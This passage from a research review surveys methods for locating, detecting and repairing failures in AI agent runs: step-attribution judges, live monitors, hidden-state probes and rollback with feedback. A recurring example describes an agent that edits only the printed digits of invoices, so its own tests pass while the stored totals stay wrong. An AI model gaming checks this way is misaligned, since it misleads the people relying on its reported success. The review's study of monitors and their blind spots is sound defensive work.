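Even if Scout had a large lead on the 258 runs, some of it could come from learning the annotators' conventions, such as whether a clumsy but harmless detour counts as a mistake. Scout had almost two thousand examples of their labelling to learn from, while the frontier judges got only a written definition. The preprint also doesn't specify whether the held-out runs involve new tasks or new attempts at tasks Scout was trained on. This matters for computer use because the team had 1,851 runs from Terminal-Bench, whose current version has only 89 tasks. The comparison would be fairer if the judges got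 a few dozen labelled examples and every model were tested on new tasks.

Science is the better test of whether Scout generalizes, since neither the tasks nor the agents' harnesses appeared in training. Scout's success in choosing among finished runs, covered later, can't replace the missing scores, because there Scout rates whole runs without identifying steps.

Scout is almost certainly cheaper to run than a frontier judge, given its size, although Rahman and colleagues report no price or running time. The main expense is the labels, which an organisation might have to produce again for a new kind of work if Scout's skill doesn't transfer.

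### Methods that need fewer labels

Several groups have tried to locate mistakes without labelling thousands of steps. One approach, used in *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), is to give a general-purpose model a better procedure. The model first writes down how the task ought to go, using only the task, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer. It doesn't see the intermediate steps yet, because an agent's reasoning can look coherent even after an early error has misled it. The model then summarises the run at several levels of detail and lists suspicious steps. For each pair, it decides whether the later step builds on the earlier one, corrects it, or introduces a new error. FALAT discards steps that didn't affect the final answer. For up to three of the remaining steps, the model judges whether correcting that step would have produced the right answer. Finally, it compares the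 chosen step with its neighbours.

FALAT's best accuracy on Who&When is 46.0% on short runs, with MiniMax 2.5, and 29.1% on long runs, with DeepSeek V3.2. A rival method, CHIEF, reached 37.3% and 10.3% with the same models. When Rafi and colleagues removed the stage of FALAT that first describes how the task ought to go, accuracy with GPT-5.4 Mini fell by 5.5 points on short runs and didn't change on long ones.

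*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents DeFA, a method that also follows dependencies between steps. DeFA maps which steps use information from earlier ones, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. With the open model GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 52.7% of all Who&When runs, compared with 17.9% when the same model read the record in a single prompt. DeFA averaged 8.7 model calls per run. The strongest competitor, ErrorProbe, reached 43.5% with 6.9 calls.

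As a control, Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps and evidence in the final comparison but removed the links showing how errors spread. Accuracy fell to 40.2%, which is good evidence that the links themselves help. But DeFA's accuracy on runs of 33 to 130 steps was only 17.2%, so long runs remain a problem even with dependency tracing.

An approach that needs less compute uses the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while reading. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from failed runs in which nobody has labelled the faulty step. Most steps in a failed run are still ordinary, so the main patterns in the hidden states mostly describe ordinary behaviour. The paper's method, SOAP, selects a band of these patterns and flags a step as suspicious if its hidden state fits them poorly.

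The steps after a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself because they are full of error messages and failed retries. SOAP therefore passes part of a later step's suspicion score back to earlier steps, in proportion to how much the model attended to each of them while processing the later step. This raises accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on short Who&When runs, but by less than half a percentage point on CORRECT-Error, a larger collection.

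SOAP has a model with 8 or 9 billion parameters read each step with its context, without writing any analysis, but the user must have access to the model's internals. Twelve unlabelled runs were enough to reach 43.4% on short runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels on a fifth of the runs to choose the band and other settings, so the claim that SOAP needs no step labels is too strong. Before any suspicion is passed back, the chosen band gives 39.2% on short runs, compared with only 12.2% for the full set of patterns. Someone applying SOAP to a new kind of agent would probably need a few dozen labelled runs, which is still far fewer than Scout's 1,904.

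Zheng and colleagues used labelled examples to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state at the end of each step, to recognise the decisive step. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short runs and 28.6% of long ones. When prompted to go step by step, the same model found it in 12.7% and 0%. They interpret this as evidence that the hidden states already contain information that is missing from the model's answers. The probe may instead have learned from its training labels what decisive steps usually look like, or how far into a run they usually come, even if the model itself had not identified the error.

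In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues identified attention heads (components that control which earlier text the model draws on) that tend to focus on the faulty step, and strengthened their influence on the written answer. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose to 30.2% on short runs and 10.7% on long ones. So the model could use some of the information, though much less than one would expect from the probe's score.

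The table compares exact step accuracy on Who&When.

| Method | Source | Model | Short runs | Long runs | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, one step at a time | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 15% | 9% | None |
| Direct prompt | Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | None |
| FALAT | Rafi and colleagues | MiniMax 2.5 | 46% | 26% | None |
| SOAP | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 34% | To choose settings |
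| Linear probe | Zheng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 48% | 29% | For training |

The studies used different subsets of the runs, so gaps of a few points mean little. A plain prompt to a recent frontier model does about as well as the specialised methods do with weaker models. Weighted by the numbers of short and long runs, GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy would be about 47% overall, not far below DeFA's 52.7%. The specialised methods mainly offer similar accuracy at a lower price, and SOAP is the strongest example. Its results support the idea, independently of Scout, that locating mistakes can be cheap. However, no method in these studies found the right step in even half of the long runs.

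### Which step is the right answer?

The same model and prompt can score very differently on different benchmarks. Deng and colleagues also tested DeFA on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a follow-up benchmark in which researchers inserted an error into each run. DeFA's accuracy rose to 80.3%. A single prompt containing the whole record scored about 70%, compared with 15% to 18% on the original Who&When. Inserted errors are probably easier to spot because they interrupt otherwise sound work. Many of the runs are also short, and the scoring sometimes accepts more than one step as correct. A high score on Pro is therefore weak evidence that a method can find naturally occurring mistakes in long runs.

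The correct answer also depends on how a benchmark defines the faulty step. In a variant of the invoice example, suppose the agent wrongly blames the printing code in its plan at step 5, then edits that code at step 7. The failure originates in the plan. Traverse's target is the first incorrect decision, and its rules cover thoughts the agent commits to as well as actions, so an annotator could defend either step. On Who&When, the decisive step depends on what would have happened after a correction. Step 7 is decisive if the agent would have continued sensibly once that step was corrected. If it would have returned to its plan and made the same edit at step 8, only a correction at step 5 would have prevented the failure.

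Read literally, the formal definition that Zhang and colleagues give makes almost any mistake decisive. A mistake counts if the run succeeds once that action is replaced with a correct one and all the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If the agent had mistyped a folder name at step 2, correcting that and everything after it would also produce a success, and step 2 would be the answer because it came first. In practice, the annotators looked for the most severe mistake that led directly to the failure, which is more sensible but more subjective. They also had to imagine the corrected run. Rerunning the agent several times from the corrected step would test their judgement, and would often show that a correction raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it.

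These differences are large enough to affect the scores. The origins that Wang, Wen and colleagues identified matched the decisive step in only 40 of 88 Who&When runs, so a locator that always found those origins would score about 45%, roughly what the better methods now score. Some of the answers marked wrong in the table above may be defensible under a slightly different definition of where the run went wrong.

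Whether a guess is too early or too late also matters to someone who wants to restart a failed run. Restarting three steps too early repeats a little sound work, but restarting three steps too late leaves the mistake in place. Both guesses are wrong under exact accuracy and right under accuracy within three steps, so neither metric distinguishes them. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that methods that score each step separately tend to guess too late.

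## Can a failure be caught cheaply while the run is still going?

Every locator described so far reads the full record of a finished run, but a live detector has only the steps taken up to that point. In the invoice run, it would have to flag the edit at step 7 after seeing only "file saved" as the result, whereas a reviewer at the end could also see that none of the agent's tests touched the database. A live detector also checks the run again after every step, so it has many chances to interrupt a run that would have succeeded.

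Clear evidence of failure tends to come late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models read complete failed runs and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. Across five collections of dialogues and agent runs, only 5% to 11% of turns were rated highly, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. Because the models rated the turns in hindsight, they may have favoured visible consequences over less obvious causes. But the terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied showed a similar delay between the decisive error and the first visible sign of trouble.

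Some detectors forecast failure instead of looking for a mistake, so they don't have to wait for one to appear. A forecast can be right at step 1 if the task is too hard for the agent. Stopping such a run saves money, but there is no mistake to undo by rolling back to an earlier step.

### How false alarms add up

A judge that is usually right about single steps can still interrupt most runs. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a live judge and found that it wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy steps. If its errors were independent, it would flag about 80% of healthy 30-step runs at least once, by the compounding formula from earlier (1 − 0.948³⁰ ≈ 0.80). The test used only 161 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the error rate, 2.0% to 13%, gives a range of 45% to 98% of healthy runs. To keep false alarms to 10%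 of 30-step runs, a judge could wrongly flag only about one healthy step in 285.

Real errors are probably not independent. A judge that mistakes an unusual but sound plan for a failing one may flag it at every step, which concentrates false alarms in a few runs. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each let through 98% of successful runs. Together they let through 98% if both stop the same runs, and 96% if they stop different ones. A developer therefore can't use the error rate per step alone to calculate how many runs a detector will interrupt.

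For a detector that produces a score, the solution is to set the alarm threshold using whole runs. The developer records the highest score in each of many successful runs, then chooses a threshold that only, say, 10% of those scores exceed. Dubey sets thresholds this way, as does *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

### Monitors that learn from healthy runs

Dubey's statistical monitor needs no examples of failure. After each step, it summarises the agent's text, the model's uncertainty about the words it produced, and facts about the action, such as which tool the agent called. A small network predicts the next summary, and the size of its error, relative to the errors it makes on healthy runs, is the surprise at that step. Healthy runs contain surprising steps too, so the monitor adds surprise up over time with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

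*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *κ*)

Here *z*ₜ is the standardised surprise at step *t*, and *κ* is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at each step. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* passes the threshold. With an allowance of 0.5, a surprise of 1 at every step would bring the total to 5 after ten steps. A single surprise of 2 would add only 1.5, which the allowance would cancel over the next three steps if their surprise were zero. The calculation takes under a millisecond per step, including preparing the summaries.

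In runs where Dubey had planted a fault, detection depended heavily on the type of fault. Across nine sets of runs, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of agents stuck in loops, but at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document. These cases are hard to detect because an agent behaves much the same with the wrong document as with the right one. Accumulating surprise helped most when the run continued for many steps after the fault. CUSUM caught 9 percentage points more failures than a simpler monitor that scores each step separately when at most three steps remained after the fault, and 40 points more when at least nine remained.

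The monitors did much worse on failures that nobody had planted. Thirty runs produced 11 of these, mostly cases where the agent stopped without giving an answer. The monitors' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, was between 0.31 and 0.42. Chance is 0.5, so failed runs tended to look *less* suspicious than healthy ones. Dubey had made the agent's output more random in these runs, so even the healthy ones differed from those used to calibrate the monitors. But after recalibration on healthy runs with the same setting, the monitors still flagged 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they give no reason to think that success on planted faults carries over to unplanted ones.

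The monitor also failed when the agent's model changed. After calibration on Qwen 2.5 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.527 on Llama 3.1 8B doing the same tasks, and it falsely flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the method can work for both models, but it has to be calibrated separately for each. Refitting takes about two seconds of computing, but collecting new runs and confirming that they are healthy takes longer.

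### Checks that recompute the result

For some failures, a program with fixed rules works better than a statistical monitor. One of Dubey's fixed-rule checks recomputes the total in an agent's answer from the agent's tool results. Another, the coverage check, confirms that the agent made every call the task required. In 120 runs, the first check caught 60% of failures and the two together caught 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% of the same failures and falsely flagged 11 of the 63 healthy runs.

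A result of 0 out of 63 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4.6%. Dubey had also studied failures in these runs before writing the checks, so a later set of 120 runs is a fairer test. In those runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in the 64 healthy runs.

These results depend on someone knowing how the answer follows from the data and which calls are necessary. For the invoice task, a programmer might check that each stored total equals the sum of its line items. The stored totals are wrong before the agent starts, so this check would fail at step 1 and keep failing until the repair was complete, however well the agent was working. It becomes informative only when the agent declares the job done. The total and coverage checks have the same limitation. They catch failures before the user receives the answer, but not early in the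 run.

Dubey's third check can work at any step because it only compares each tool result with the forms that tool can return. It raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs with corrupted tool results and 44% of loops, nearly always within one step. It caught none of the other planted faults.

Rules can also describe how an agent is allowed to work. Huang and colleagues wrote five for a retail service agent, one of which requires refunds to go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. In the records of 359 runs, checks against these rules found violations in 19 of 94 failed runs and 21 of 265 successful ones. Such checks find real misconduct but predict task failure poorly.

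Others need to replicate Dubey's results. Dubey worked alone, mostly with agents built on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and only 770 of the study's 2,823 runs used real tools. The Llama agent failed 110 of 120 runs on the task used to test the checks, and the checks caught all 110 failures. But a stronger agent would probably make fewer arithmetic errors and more mistakes that no simple rule covers.

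### Models trained on finished runs

An organisation that has kept records of many runs and knows which ones failed can train a model to predict whether a new run will fail. PrefixGuard is one such model, and it is very small. A fixed program turns each step into a short record of the action, the tool and the result, and a recurrent network updates a risk score as each record arrives. Huang and colleagues used a language model once to help write the program, but PrefixGuard doesn't call one to score a step.

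They trained separate versions to predict failure either within a given number of steps or at any later point. The table shows the percentage of failed runs caught, the percentage of successful runs falsely flagged, and the average percentage of a failed run remaining at the first alarm, counting missed failures as zero. The thresholds were set to target 10% false alarms.

| Benchmark | Within 3 steps: caught | False alarms | Still to come | At any point: caught | False alarms | Still to come |
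|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51 | 7 | 4 | 66 | 9 | 40 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | >99 | 12 | 17 | 88 | 11 | 55 |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 74 | 9 | 6 | 70 | 10 | 56 |
| Terminal-Bench (terminal) | 96 | 10 | 22 | 88 | 11 | 62 |

Recall, averaged over all versions, ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. The Terminal-Bench result for failure at any point is especially strong. Among the failures the detector caught, the first alarm came on average less than a third of the way through the run.

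However, every task in the test set also appeared in training. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so PrefixGuard had about 270 training runs for each of them and could have learned which tasks agents usually fail. It could also have learned to recognise weaker agents by their style. A detector that relied on these patterns would still be useful to a company that runs the same jobs every day with the same agents. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

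PrefixGuard's precision would also be lower with a more reliable agent. About two thirds of the Terminal-Bench runs failed, and roughly 94% of its alarms were correct. If an agent succeeded 90% of the time and PrefixGuard's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 47% of its alarms would be correct.

A prompted judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did much worse than PrefixGuard at predicting failure within three steps, and on SkillsBench it was no better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair because the judge had to predict when the run would end as well as whether it would fail. The comparison also used a sample of only 200 unfinished runs.

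Baidya and colleagues asked frontier models a more natural question, how likely the run was to eventually fail, and tuned the prompt for each benchmark. Their own monitor combines a 0.6-billion-parameter text encoder with small networks trained only on final outcomes. On AppWorld, where agents use software tools, its best accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 78.5% for the best frontier model. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, the frontier model did better, at 96.6% to the monitor's 94.3%. On both benchmarks, the monitor balanced accuracy and early warning better overall.

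The difference in cost was much larger. On AppWorld, each decision cost about $0.03 with GPT-5.2 and $0.000025 with the small monitor. Over a 30-step run, that is 90 cents compared with less than a tenth of a cent. GPT-5.2 would also add nearly two minutes to the run, and the small monitor about three seconds. Across the five benchmarks, the small monitor was between 1,103 and 3,749 times cheaper per decision.

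Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to identify the faulty step during a run, which neither PrefixGuard's risk score nor Baidya and colleagues' monitor does. After each step, the model processes the run so far and either lets the run continue or identifies the decisive mistake and the agent responsible. Its training data includes pairs of records that are identical except that one stops just before the mistake and the other includes it, so the correct answer is to continue for the first and to flag the mistake for the second.

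On held-out runs, AgentForesight scored 66.4 on a version of F1 that requires finding the exact step, compared with 46.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of that lead comes from fewer false alarms. AgentForesight raised false alarms in 2.4% of safe runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek. The two were closer on failed runs, where AgentForesight found the exact step in 59.5% and DeepSeek in 54.0%.

The 2.4% figure is probably optimistic for ordinary work, because Zhang, Zhu and colleagues removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a step that strayed from its goal. Many real successes include errors that the agent later fixes, and AgentForesight might flag those. Some of the failures came from errors that the researchers inserted, which tend to be easier to spot, and language models labelled the rest. Of the 771 failed runs that Dubey analysed from this collection, 61% ended within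 three steps of the mistake, which leaves little time to intervene. Dubey's own monitor ranked the runs fairly well (AUROC 0.745), but at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, it caught only 4.8% of the failures.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested live detection on Who&When and reported a step accuracy of 57.7% for AgentForesight and 38.1% for GPT-4.1. However, the published percentages can't all come from the same number of runs. AgentForesight's score fits 15 correct steps out of 26, for example, while Gemini 3 Flash's 32.6% fits 14 out of 43. This suggests each score covers only the runs in which the model raised an alarm. If so, the scores measure how accurate each model's alarms were, but not how many of the faulty steps it found.

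Scout is even smaller than AgentForesight. Its training labels don't rely on hindsight, so they could suit a live detector, but Rahman and colleagues tested Scout only on finished runs.

### Reading the agent's hidden states

An agent's hidden states can reveal likely failure before its behaviour does. Ruan and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a run's outcome from the agent's hidden state at the end of each action. With Qwen 2.5 7B playing TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, the probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. At that point, predictions based on visible behaviour, such as error messages and the probability the model gave its own words, were barely better than chance.

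After one round, the agent has hardly had time to make a mistake, so a score that high is unlikely to come mainly from detecting mistakes. The probe may be detecting how hard the task is for the agent, or whether the agent has understood it. The test tasks weren't in the probe's training data, so the score doesn't come simply from memorizing which tasks fail.

Ruan and colleagues used the probes to abandon runs early, with a check after each of the first six rounds. They searched for the combination of thresholds that saved the most tokens while preserving a chosen share of successful runs. With about 10% of successes lost, the six checks saved between 25% and 60% of generated tokens, depending on the model and task. The best single check saved between 3% and 40%. If 60% of tokens were saved, the agent would complete about 2.3 times as many tasks per token, because it would keep 90% of its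 successes while generating 40% of the text. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the user can start another run, but not if each run matters. Ruan and colleagues did not test whether using the saved tokens for new attempts would raise the success rate.

Guaranteeing a low rate of false aborts takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer tests a fixed detector on *n* successful runs and it lets all of them finish. The developer can then be 95% confident that the detector lets at least a share *p* of successful runs finish, where *p*ⁿ = 0.05. Even for a perfect detector, guaranteeing 98% takes about 149 successful runs, and 99% takes about 299.

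The agents had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and worked for at most 20 rounds on crafting and simulated shopping tasks, so the results are weak evidence about frontier agents on long jobs. A company that rents its agent through an API also can't read the agent's hidden states. Dubey accepts that hidden states are more informative than visible behaviour and offers the statistical monitor for developers who can't access them.

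### Calling a costly judge only when needed

In escalation, a low-compute monitor scores every step, and a judge that needs more compute checks only the suspicious ones. Dubey tested this in a simulation, at first assuming that the judge catches 90% of failures when called and raises false alarms 2% of the time. Escalation achieved 82% of the detection the judge would achieve by checking every step, with about 8% of the calls.

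Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 54.8% of failures and had the 5.2% false-alarm rate used in the calculation above. When the same simulation used these figures, escalation still needed only 6% of the calls, but recovered detection fell to 43%. A plausible reason is that a judge called at every step has several chances to detect a persistent failure. A judge that catches 55% of failures per call would catch 98% in five independent calls, but escalation may give it only one or two.

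Calling the judge less often also reduces false alarms. In a 30-step run, 6% of steps is about two calls. If the judge's verdict were final and its errors were independent, it would falsely flag about 10% of healthy runs, compared with 80% if it checked every step. This may be a stronger reason to use escalation than the reduction in calls.

A judge that could overrule the monitor would dismiss most of its correct alarms about corrupted information. Gemini caught all 21 cases in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted information, while the monitor caught every case of corruption in the same runs. A better design would send some kinds of alarm straight to a person. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a stronger judge should recover more than 43%. But DeepSeek V4 Pro raised false alarms in 43% of safe runs, which suggests that newer models still need careful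 testing before they are used as live judges.

### What "cheap" covers

All these methods are cheap to run compared with a frontier judge at every step, but the other costs differ.

| Method | Cost of each check | What developers need first | When they must redo the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | Under a millisecond | Runs confirmed to be healthy | New model, tools or sampling settings |
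| Deterministic checks | Negligible | Rules for the task and its tools | New task or tools |
| PrefixGuard | One update of a tiny network | About 4,000 to 24,000 runs with known outcomes | Unknown for new tasks and agents |
| Baidya and colleagues' monitor | 34 to 112 milliseconds | Runs with known outcomes (813 in the smallest case) | Possibly with a new domain or agent |
| AgentForesight | One call to a 7-billion-parameter model | Runs with the faulty step labelled | Some sign of transfer to new systems |
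| Hidden-state probes | A small calculation, plus the cost of extracting the states | The model's weights and about 800 runs with known outcomes | New model or a change in tasks |

AgentForesight uses the most computation. Unless the software reuses earlier computation, the model has to reread the whole record so far after every step. Over a 30-step run with steps of equal length, it would process about 15 times as much text as a model that reads the finished record once.

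For the other methods, preparation may cost more than running the detector. Suppose a company needs 800 runs with known outcomes, and a person paid $50 an hour takes five minutes to check each one. The labels would cost about $3,300, enough to have GPT-5.2 check about 3,700 runs of 30 steps at the AppWorld price. A company with fewer runs to check might do better with the frontier judge, especially if it changes its agent several times a year and has to collect new labels each time.

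Many organisations record outcomes automatically, so the labels take almost no work to collect, but they may be wrong. The invoice run passed the agent's own tests, and a monitor trained on records like that would learn to classify runs that adjust the printed digits as successful.

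## Can an agent repair a run once it is told of a mistake?

An alarm has no effect until the harness acts on it. The harness can add a warning to the agent's context and let the run continue, roll the run back to an earlier step, or start the task again. Rahman and colleagues compared agents that noticed their mistakes with agents that didn't, but the two groups may have made different mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show how much a warning helps. A fairer test is to try each kind of help on the same set of failed runs.

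### Rechecking without outside feedback

The form of help that takes the fewest resources is having the agent review its own work. In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), an agent writes a short critique of a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. The agent receives a signal about how the attempt went, such as a failed test, so it doesn't have to discover the failure unaided.

Without such a signal, the results are much worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, as evidence that unaided self-correction is unreliable and can lower accuracy. For instance, a model with 80 of 100 answers right would drop to 78 if rechecking fixed six wrong answers but spoiled eight right ones.

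Later work found more success at correcting errors in the middle of reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' written mathematical reasoning and let them continue. A range of open models, including models without special training for long reasoning, often corrected the error within the same response, sometimes explicitly and sometimes by carrying on correctly. The two findings are compatible, since correcting a wrong number halfway through a calculation is easier than deciding whether a finished answer is wrong. Planted errors are also easier to spot than a model's own. In the invoice run, the false belief was the agent's own, and everything it did after step 7 agreed with that belief.

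Some models find it hard to abandon their own wrong answers. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected questions that four open models had each answered wrongly from memory. They gave the models passages containing the correct answer, with or without the model's wrong answer earlier in the conversation. Including the wrong answer, stated confidently, lowered the accuracy of Nvidia's Nemotron by 16.1 percentage points. The other three models lost two points or less. When a user insisted that the wrong answer was right, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and OpenAI's gpt-oss lost 12.6. For a model like Nemotron, this is a reason to roll back, which removes the mistaken text from the context, rather than add a warning after it.

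### Rolling back and trying again

Dubey ran the most carefully controlled repair experiment so far, though it was small. It used 55 runs with wrong results, all flagged by the fixed-rule checks described earlier. For each run, the harness rebuilt the conversation up to the last step where the agent gathered facts, and the agent continued from there with fresh model calls. The conditions differed only in the message given to the agent at that point. Dubey repeated each condition three times and graded the results against an answer key that was kept out of the repair prompts.

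| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered | p-value against resampling | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 16% | | 14.7 |
| An instruction to recheck | 36% | 0.035 | 5.8 |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 0.0005 | 6.4 |
| The check's finding, with values | 36% | 0.019 | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 | 7.2 |
| An adaptive choice of response | 21% | 0.61 | 10.6 |

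The resampling row is the control for luck. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt can succeed by chance, and when only failed runs are retried, these successes look like repairs. If an agent solves a certain kind of task half the time, about half of its failed runs on such tasks will succeed on a rerun, whatever message the agent gets. Naming the failed check raises the success rate by 45 percentage points compared with leaving the failed runs alone, but by only 29 compared with resampling.

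Dubey compared five messages or policies with the same control, which raises the chance of a false positive. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.01 here. Only the message that named the failed check had a p-value below that. Dubey acknowledges that the results for the general instruction and the message with values are suggestive.

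Giving the agent more information did not help. The message with values contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs, but only about 20 runs recovered in that condition, so in at least about six runs the agent was given the right total and still failed. This doesn't show that including values does harm, because the difference between 45% and 36% is only five runs and the study includes no direct test of it. For the same reason, the experiment can't establish that naming the check works better than a general instruction to recheck.

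The control may also have been a little weak. The original runs used a sampling temperature of 0.2, at which repeated attempts tend to be similar. If the reruns used it too, resampling was less likely to find a different answer than it would have been at a higher temperature.

Across all 120 runs, telling the agent which check had failed raised task success from 52% to 73% and required about one extra model call per run. It repaired 25 runs and broke none, because the checks had raised no false alarms. Plain resampling would have repaired about nine of the same runs and brought success to roughly 60%, so the message itself accounts for about 13 points of the 21-point gain.

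These repairs didn't depend on locating the first mistake. Each rollback returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step, and the message mentioned a check but no step. This rule suits tasks where the agent collects figures and then adds them up, since many of the mistakes come at the end. In the invoice run, the agent would probably have read some files again after step 7, so the same rule would have left the bad edit in place.

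Dubey also tried automatic repair on 25 live runs with planted faults, five for each kind of fault. Retrying fixed four of the five agents that had drifted from their goal and none of the other runs. Retrying a broken tool gives the same broken result. The alarm still saved money on agents stuck in loops, because the harness ended those runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

### Diagnosing the failure before the next attempt

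A more ambitious approach is to work out why a run failed and guide the agent's next attempt. The system in *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps of a failed run depend on earlier ones. One detector, trained on 21,143 successful runs from other kinds of task, looks for unusual behaviour, and another looks for steps that are unusual within the run. A separate language model reads the suspicious parts, states the likely cause and supplies the material for short instructions, which the agent reads at the start of its next attempt. The system also records which problems earlier attempts have fixed.

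The test used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with tools and company policies. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of 261 tasks at first, and each method then had up to three more attempts at the failed tasks. The table gives the percentage of these that each method solved.

| Feedback before each new attempt | All domains (123 tasks) | Banking (83 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind retry) | 43 | 27 |
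| The evaluator's assessment of the failed run | 39 | 20 |
| The agent's own critique (Reflexion) | 45 | 27 |
| AgentTether's diagnosis | 60 | 47 |
| AgentTether's diagnosis and reminders during the run | 69 | 59 |

Blind retry resamples with the same maximum number of attempts as AgentTether, so luck doesn't explain AgentTether's lead. The simpler methods add little beyond blind retry. Reflexion, for example, solved 55 tasks, and blind retry solved 53. An agent that knows it failed but has to work out why by itself seems to gain almost nothing from its explanation, at least on these tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Banking, blind retry solved 17% of the failed tasks, the diagnosis alone 60%, and the full system 65%. In the main experiment, the full system also used about 13% fewer tokens than blind retry because its agents needed fewer turns.

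AgentTether adds reminders because agents stop following good advice. In 173 reruns that began with a diagnosis, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues recorded when the agent first broke one of the diagnosis's instructions. By step 5, 71% of the agents had broken none, but by step 13 that share had fallen below half. AgentTether watches the new attempt and adds a correction when the agent repeats itself, drifts from the guidance, or is about to finish without taking a required action. On Banking, the reminders led to 13 repairs that the diagnosis alone had missed, but three tasks that the diagnosis alone had repaired now failed. In those three, the system intervened about 29 times per task, compared with 11 in the tasks it helped, and agents kept making new plans when they needed to act.

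It is unclear how much of this depends on finding the right step. On Banking, the step that AgentTether rated most suspicious was a median of 5.5 steps from the earliest required action that the agent got wrong, barely better than the 6.0 for a simple rule that favours the end of the run. But when Zhao, Zhang and colleagues removed the detector trained on successful runs, Banking repairs fell from 59% to 28%, about the same as blind retry. Perhaps the wider region matters more than the exact step, since the parts that AgentTether marked as suspicious included the wrong action in 72% of runs. An independent repeat would be useful, because it is odd that a detector with such a small advantage in locating mistakes makes so much difference to repairs.

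All these methods also had help that isn't available in ordinary work. The benchmark's evaluator determined which runs needed repair and when to stop, and AgentTether's diagnosis used evidence from that evaluation. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, especially as the evaluator's assessment alone did worse than nothing. But in the invoice example, every check the agent ran had passed, so nothing would have triggered AgentTether.

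*AgentDebug* describes a similar system that isolates the root cause of a failure and gives the agent corrective feedback. Its abstract reports a 26% relative improvement in task success on household, web-shopping and general-assistant tasks, but doesn't mention a resampling control, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If an agent solves 40% of tasks and a blind second attempt recovers 16% of its failures, as it did in Dubey's experiment, success rises to about 50%, a relative improvement of 24%.

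*AgentDebugX*, by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, presents an open-source toolkit that detects a failure, traces its cause, turns the diagnosis into a recovery and reruns the task. It traces the cause because the step where an error surfaces is often not the step that caused it. A rerun might succeed even without the diagnosis, so any repair rate for the toolkit would also need a comparison with blind retries.

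### Correct information that goes unused

In all these experiments, many runs failed again even with good feedback. One cause is that the agent never uses the feedback. Pagadala and colleagues gave two search agents a passage containing the decisive evidence at the start of each task, then let them search as they liked. Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs, but Nemotron did in only 21 of 51. In 19 of its runs, Nemotron searched until it reached the 20-round limit and then returned no answer, even when the harness removed the search tool and asked for an answer.

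Nemotron could understand the passages. In a separate test without search tools, it answered the same questions from the same passages correctly 89% of the time. Its difficulty was finishing the run, so a better rule for when to stop might help more than better evidence. The strict scoring also rejected a few correct answers because of their formatting, and accepting them would raise Nemotron's total to 25.

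Less direct help had less effect. When Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports a similar problem in scientific investigations, where agents usually encountered the evidence that could distinguish between competing explanations but often failed to act on it.

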